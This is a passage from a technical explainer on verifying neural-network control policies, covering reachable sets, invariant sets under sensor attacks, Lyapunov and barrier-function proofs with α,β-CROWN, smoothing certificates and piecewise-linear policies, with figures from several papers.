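Reach-LP also ran on larger systems. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and a policy with two layers of 32 neurons, it bounded the states over 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, in 0.11 seconds. A model of a Space Station component with 270 state variables took about 25 seconds. Everett and colleagues plot only two of those variables and give no error figure, so the result is better evidence of speed than of tightness. On an oscillator whose equations include a cubic term, the bounds were looser because the dynamics had to be relaxed as well as the policy. Reach-LP's bounds can also cover worst-case sensor noise and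 disturbances.

Real motors can apply only a limited range of control, but the linear bounds on the policy's output can exceed that range. Everett and colleagues add two ReLUs that clip the control to its permitted range. The linear lower bound on each of these ReLUs needs a slope of 0, since any other slope could let the bound on the control go beyond the limit.

#### How the error grows

Every method in the comparison became less accurate with each step, because loose bounds at one step loosen the bounds at the next, as they do from layer to layer in a deep network.

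Boxes also add error, even without a network. Suppose a system rotates its two state variables by 45° at each step, starting from a square. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. If each step starts from the previous step's box, the computed box after eight steps is 16 times as wide as the true set, which has rotated back to the original square.

One remedy is to join T copies of the policy and dynamics into a single calculation and substitute backwards through all of them to the initial state. This gives the exact answer in the rotation example, but it takes about T times as long as T separate one-step passes, because the time for backward substitution grows with the square of the number of layers. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes this trade-off and uses the one-step version. *Efficient Interaction-Aware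 Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) builds closed-loop bounds for systems that change continuously in time by connecting bounds on the system to bounds on the network.

#### Working backwards from a target

Some analyses take a known target and find the starting states that lead to it. If the target is a goal, the computed set must contain only states certain to reach it, so Everett and colleagues keep a state only if every control within CROWN's bounds would take it to the goal.

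Loose bounds can leave this set empty. In the one-variable system, every state from −1 to 1 moves to 0, which is in the target range of −0.25 to 0.25. But Fast-Lin's bounds on the next state are −0.5 and 0.5, so the method would keep no states. Splitting the states at 0 would recover all of them. Everett and colleagues found similar gaps on the double integrator, and finer splitting filled most of them.

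If the target is an obstacle, the set may include some safe states but must contain every state that could lead to a collision. The algorithm HyBReach-LP, from *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), computes boxes by linear programming and reduces the build-up of error by including the CROWN bounds from all later steps as constraints.

### Perturbations that never stop

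Reachable sets cover a fixed number of steps, so a guarantee for all time needs an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside.

The one-variable system has such a set even if its sensor is wrong at every step. Suppose the observation can be off by up to 0.1 and the state is between −0.3 and 0.3. The observation is then between −0.4 and 0.4, and Fast-Lin proves that the policy's output is within 0.2 of minus the observation. Adding the sensor error of 0.1 puts the next state between −0.3 and 0.3 again, so the state can never leave this range. This certified range is three times as wide as the true range, ±0.1. With CROWN's default slopes, the computed range would grow by 0.2 on each side at every step, so there would be no certificate.

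Wang and colleagues use the same idea for larger systems with a linear model. They average the policy's upper and lower linear bounds to get a linear controller, and treat the rest of the policy's output as a bounded disturbance. If the system is stable under the linear controller alone, the total effect of past disturbances is finite. The algorithm starts with a small range of observations, computes how far the disturbances could push the system, and enlarges the range until the result fits inside it. If the state exceeds the user's limit first, the attempt fails.

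Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart and pole, using a three-layer policy network with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. The attacker could change the measured pole angle at every step, indefinitely. The method certified that the pole would stay within 0.7° of upright under attacks of up to about 0.074°. A traditional method, which uses only a bound on how strongly the policy can amplify its input, certified this for attacks of up to 0.014°. The comparison favoured the traditional method because Wang and colleagues estimated its bound by sampling, which can only underestimate it.

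These attacks are tiny. CARRL got a full score on cartpole under an attack nearly 60 times as large, but that score was measured rather than proven. CARRL's proofs cover only single decisions.

The same experiment shows why random testing is a poor substitute for a proof. With random errors of up to 0.07°, the pole never tilted more than 0.073° in a million simulated steps. An attack timed to the system's natural rhythm, like pushes on a swing, tilted it by 0.44° with errors no larger than 0.07°.

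The main comparison uses a linear approximation of the cart and pole. Wang and colleagues also learned a model from 100 short episodes and added an allowance for its errors, which gave a certificate close to the one for the true linear model. They estimated the allowance by resampling the data, so the certificate holds only if that estimate is large enough, which is probable but not certain. The method proves that the state stays within limits but does not prove that it settles at the upright position.

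### Stability proofs with Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V can prove that a system settles at a target state. It gives each state a number, somewhat like energy, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Let g(x) be the next state after the policy has acted in state x. If

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1, then V shrinks towards zero and the state approaches the target. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value in 44 steps. The proof checks one step, but applies to every later step as long as the system stays where the inequality holds.

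That condition needs care, because a verifier such as α,β-CROWN works on a box, and the system might leave the box while V is falling. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, therefore consider only states in the box where V is below some level ρ. For every x in the box, the verifier has to prove that one of these holds:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is in the box

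From any state in the box where V is below the level, the system then moves to another state in the box with a lower V, so it can never leave this set of states. The set is part of the region of attraction, the starting states from which the system converges to the target. V is often a neural network too. The verifier treats the policy, the dynamics and V as one calculation, so terms that they share can cancel.

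In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), α,β-CROWN checks the condition by branch and bound, splitting the box of states. Repeating the check with different values of ρ finds the largest region the verifier can certify. The work also extended the verifier to trigonometric functions, which appear in the equations of many mechanical systems.

The decrease is hardest to prove near the target, where V(g(x)) and V(x) are both close to zero and even a small error in the bounds can hide it. In the one-variable system with V(x) = x², Fast-Lin's range of ±0.5 for the next state shows only that V will be at most 0.25. This proves a decrease for states more than 0.5 from the target, but not for closer ones. A smaller box reduces that distance, but never to zero. Splitting the box exactly at 0 solves the problem here because it makes both neurons stable.

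*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* changes the splitting rule so that the verifier tends to split at the target. Li and colleagues describe two other options: allowing a small tolerance in the inequality, or leaving a small region around the target out of the proof. The second option proves that the system reaches that region and stays there, but not that it settles at the exact target.

#### Disturbances, continuous time and safe regions

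The same approach can cover disturbances. If one can raise V by at most ν at each step, then

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν

V stays below ρ as long as ν is at most κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, V stays below 1 indefinitely, even if disturbances add 0.1 to it at every step.

For continuous-time systems, the condition is on the rate of change of V, which depends on V's gradient. The auto_LiRPA library can add the gradient calculation to the network's graph and bound it like any other operation. Li and colleagues also require the system to move inwards wherever the region meets the edge of the box.

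A barrier function h can prove that a system is safe even if the system never converges to an equilibrium. It is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. h may decrease no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so the system must slow its approach to the edge of the safe region and cannot cross it.

#### When the proof fails

A Lyapunov proof can fail for more reasons than a robustness test can. The system may be unstable, the bounds may be too loose, or V may be unsuitable even though another function would work. Researchers therefore often train the policy and V together. One method searches for states that break the condition and adds them to the training data. Another includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss and splits the box during training wherever the bounds stay too loose. Li and colleagues report that the second method produced a model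 five times faster to verify for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions.

As with splitting for CARRL, the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of variables. α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, but dividing the range of each of six state variables into ten intervals produces a million boxes.

### Safety when the agent sees images

Lyapunov functions and reachable sets describe positions and speeds, but many learned policies receive camera images, and a collision is hard to define in terms of pixels. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) divides the policy into two networks. The first estimates the state from the image, and the second, a Q-network, uses that estimate to choose an action. Training the first network requires the true states, which a simulator can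 supply.

Their algorithm certifies safety for a limited number of steps from a given starting state:

1. It bounds how far a perturbation of size ε can move the estimated state.
2. It uses α,β-CROWN to bound the Q-values over that range, and keeps every action the attacker might be able to cause.
3. It simulates each of those actions and repeats the process from each resulting state.
4. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, ε is certified, and the algorithm tries a larger value.

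The guarantee covers an attacker who plans several moves ahead. It requires a simulator that gives the correct next state for any action, but not equations for the dynamics.

Loose bounds slow the algorithm as well as reducing the certified size, because every action they fail to rule out creates another branch. In the worked Q-network, separate CROWN bounds on the Q-values fail to rule out action 2, just as IBP's did. If the same happened at each of ten steps, the algorithm would follow 1,024 sequences of actions instead of one. Some would probably end in an unsafe state that no real attack could reach, and the certificate would fail. Bounding the difference between the Q-values would remove these branches.

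### Randomised smoothing

CROP's smoothed agents use randomised smoothing, which doesn't need bound propagation. Its certificates rely on the fact that a small shift in an observation can only slightly change the distribution of its noisy versions. Wu and colleagues offer median smoothing, a version of this method, as an alternative to α,β-CROWN in the first step of their algorithm when ε limits Euclidean distance.

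Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the agent uses the median of the network's outputs over many noisy copies of an observation. If an attacker moves the observation by a distance ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original outputs:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For ε = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. The agent estimates these percentiles from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%, while a bound from CROWN holds with certainty apart from rounding error.

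The same reasoning applies to the total reward of an episode. The perturbations at all steps can be treated as one long vector, whose norm is √T times the size of each perturbation if all T are equally large. For an attack fixed in advance, the median total reward is then at least a certain percentile of the rewards without an attack. With perturbations of 0.05σ at each step, this is the 31st percentile for 100 steps but only about the 6th for 1,000. Long episodes therefore weaken these certificates, as they do reachable sets, but the cause here is the growing total perturbation rather than accumulated relaxation error. The method needs many complete episodes instead of a model, and the agent has to perform well despite its own noise.

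Wu and colleagues object that earlier smoothing methods for reinforcement learning certified only that the policy's choice stays the same or that the reward stays above some level, and that neither is the same as safety. In CARRL's pedestrian task, for example, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -0.25 for a collision, so a guaranteed average reward of 0.98 would still allow one collision in every 100 episodes. The objection applies to reward design as well as smoothing, since a much larger penalty for collisions would make the reward bound more informative about safety.

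### Policies that are linear in pieces

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* that over-estimation makes it a mistake to train an ordinary network first and verify it afterwards. The verifier has to relax both the network and the nonlinear dynamics, and the errors multiply over time. They also find the error from the network unpredictable, since results can differ greatly between two networks for the same task even when only their weights differ.

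Their alternative divides the state space into a grid of cells before training. The network receives only the limits of the current cell and outputs the coefficients of a linear rule, such as

action = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂

Every state in a cell gets the same coefficients, so the policy is exactly linear there. After training, the verifier can replace the network with a short list of linear rules and needs to relax only the dynamics. In the one-variable system, for example, the verifier computes the next state as exactly 0 when the policy is written as −x. All the error in the earlier table came from writing the same function with two ReLUs.

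Tian and colleagues compared their tool, LinCon, with Polar and Verisig 2.0, which approximate ordinary policy networks by polynomials with error terms. LinCon verified all 26 combinations of task and network, Polar verified 20, and Verisig 2.0 verified nine. Verisig 2.0 cannot handle ReLU networks, which were used in 12 of the combinations. On one task with three state variables, LinCon took about 3.3 seconds for every network size, while Verisig 2.0 took 157 seconds for the smaller tanh network and 1,443 seconds for the larger one.

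The hardest task was a quadrotor with 12 state variables. LinCon computed tight reachable sets for 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, while the other tools completed only two steps before the two-hour time limit.

However, LinCon checked policies designed to be easy for it to verify, while the other tools checked ordinary networks. Tian and colleagues found similar rewards and resistance to random noise for both kinds of policy, so the restriction seems to have reduced performance little on these tasks. But the number of cells suggests that the tasks did not need a complex policy. Cartpole needed 16 cells, while one cell was enough for the quadrotor to reach the required reward. A policy with one cell is a single linear rule, and control engineers could verify such rules long before neural networks.

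A harder task might need many cells. Cutting each of 12 state variables in half produces 4,096, and a grid over the pixels of an image would be infeasible. The comparison also leaves out CROWN-based tools, so it is more direct evidence of over-estimation in polynomial methods than in joint linear bounds with splitting. Training with the verifier's bounds, as Li and colleagues describe, can also make a policy easier to verify, and it keeps the ordinary network.

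### Evidence from hardware

The measured results for reachable sets, persistent perturbations and piecewise linear policies all come from simulation, including those for the Space Station model and the quadrotors. None of these experiments tested a certificate on a physical robot or a deployed system.

A proof about a model of a machine applies to the machine itself only if the model's error has a known bound. Wang and colleagues include such a bound in their theorem, and Everett and colleagues allow for bounded noise in the sensors and the motion. Both bounds have to come from measurements of the real machine, and a gust of wind or a worn motor could push the error or noise beyond them.

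Everett and colleagues name perception as the main obstacle to use in safety-critical systems. Their sensor model adds a small error to each state variable, but many robots use another neural network to estimate their state from cameras or lidar. That network's errors depend on the scene, and a sensor's data sheet does not give a limit for them.
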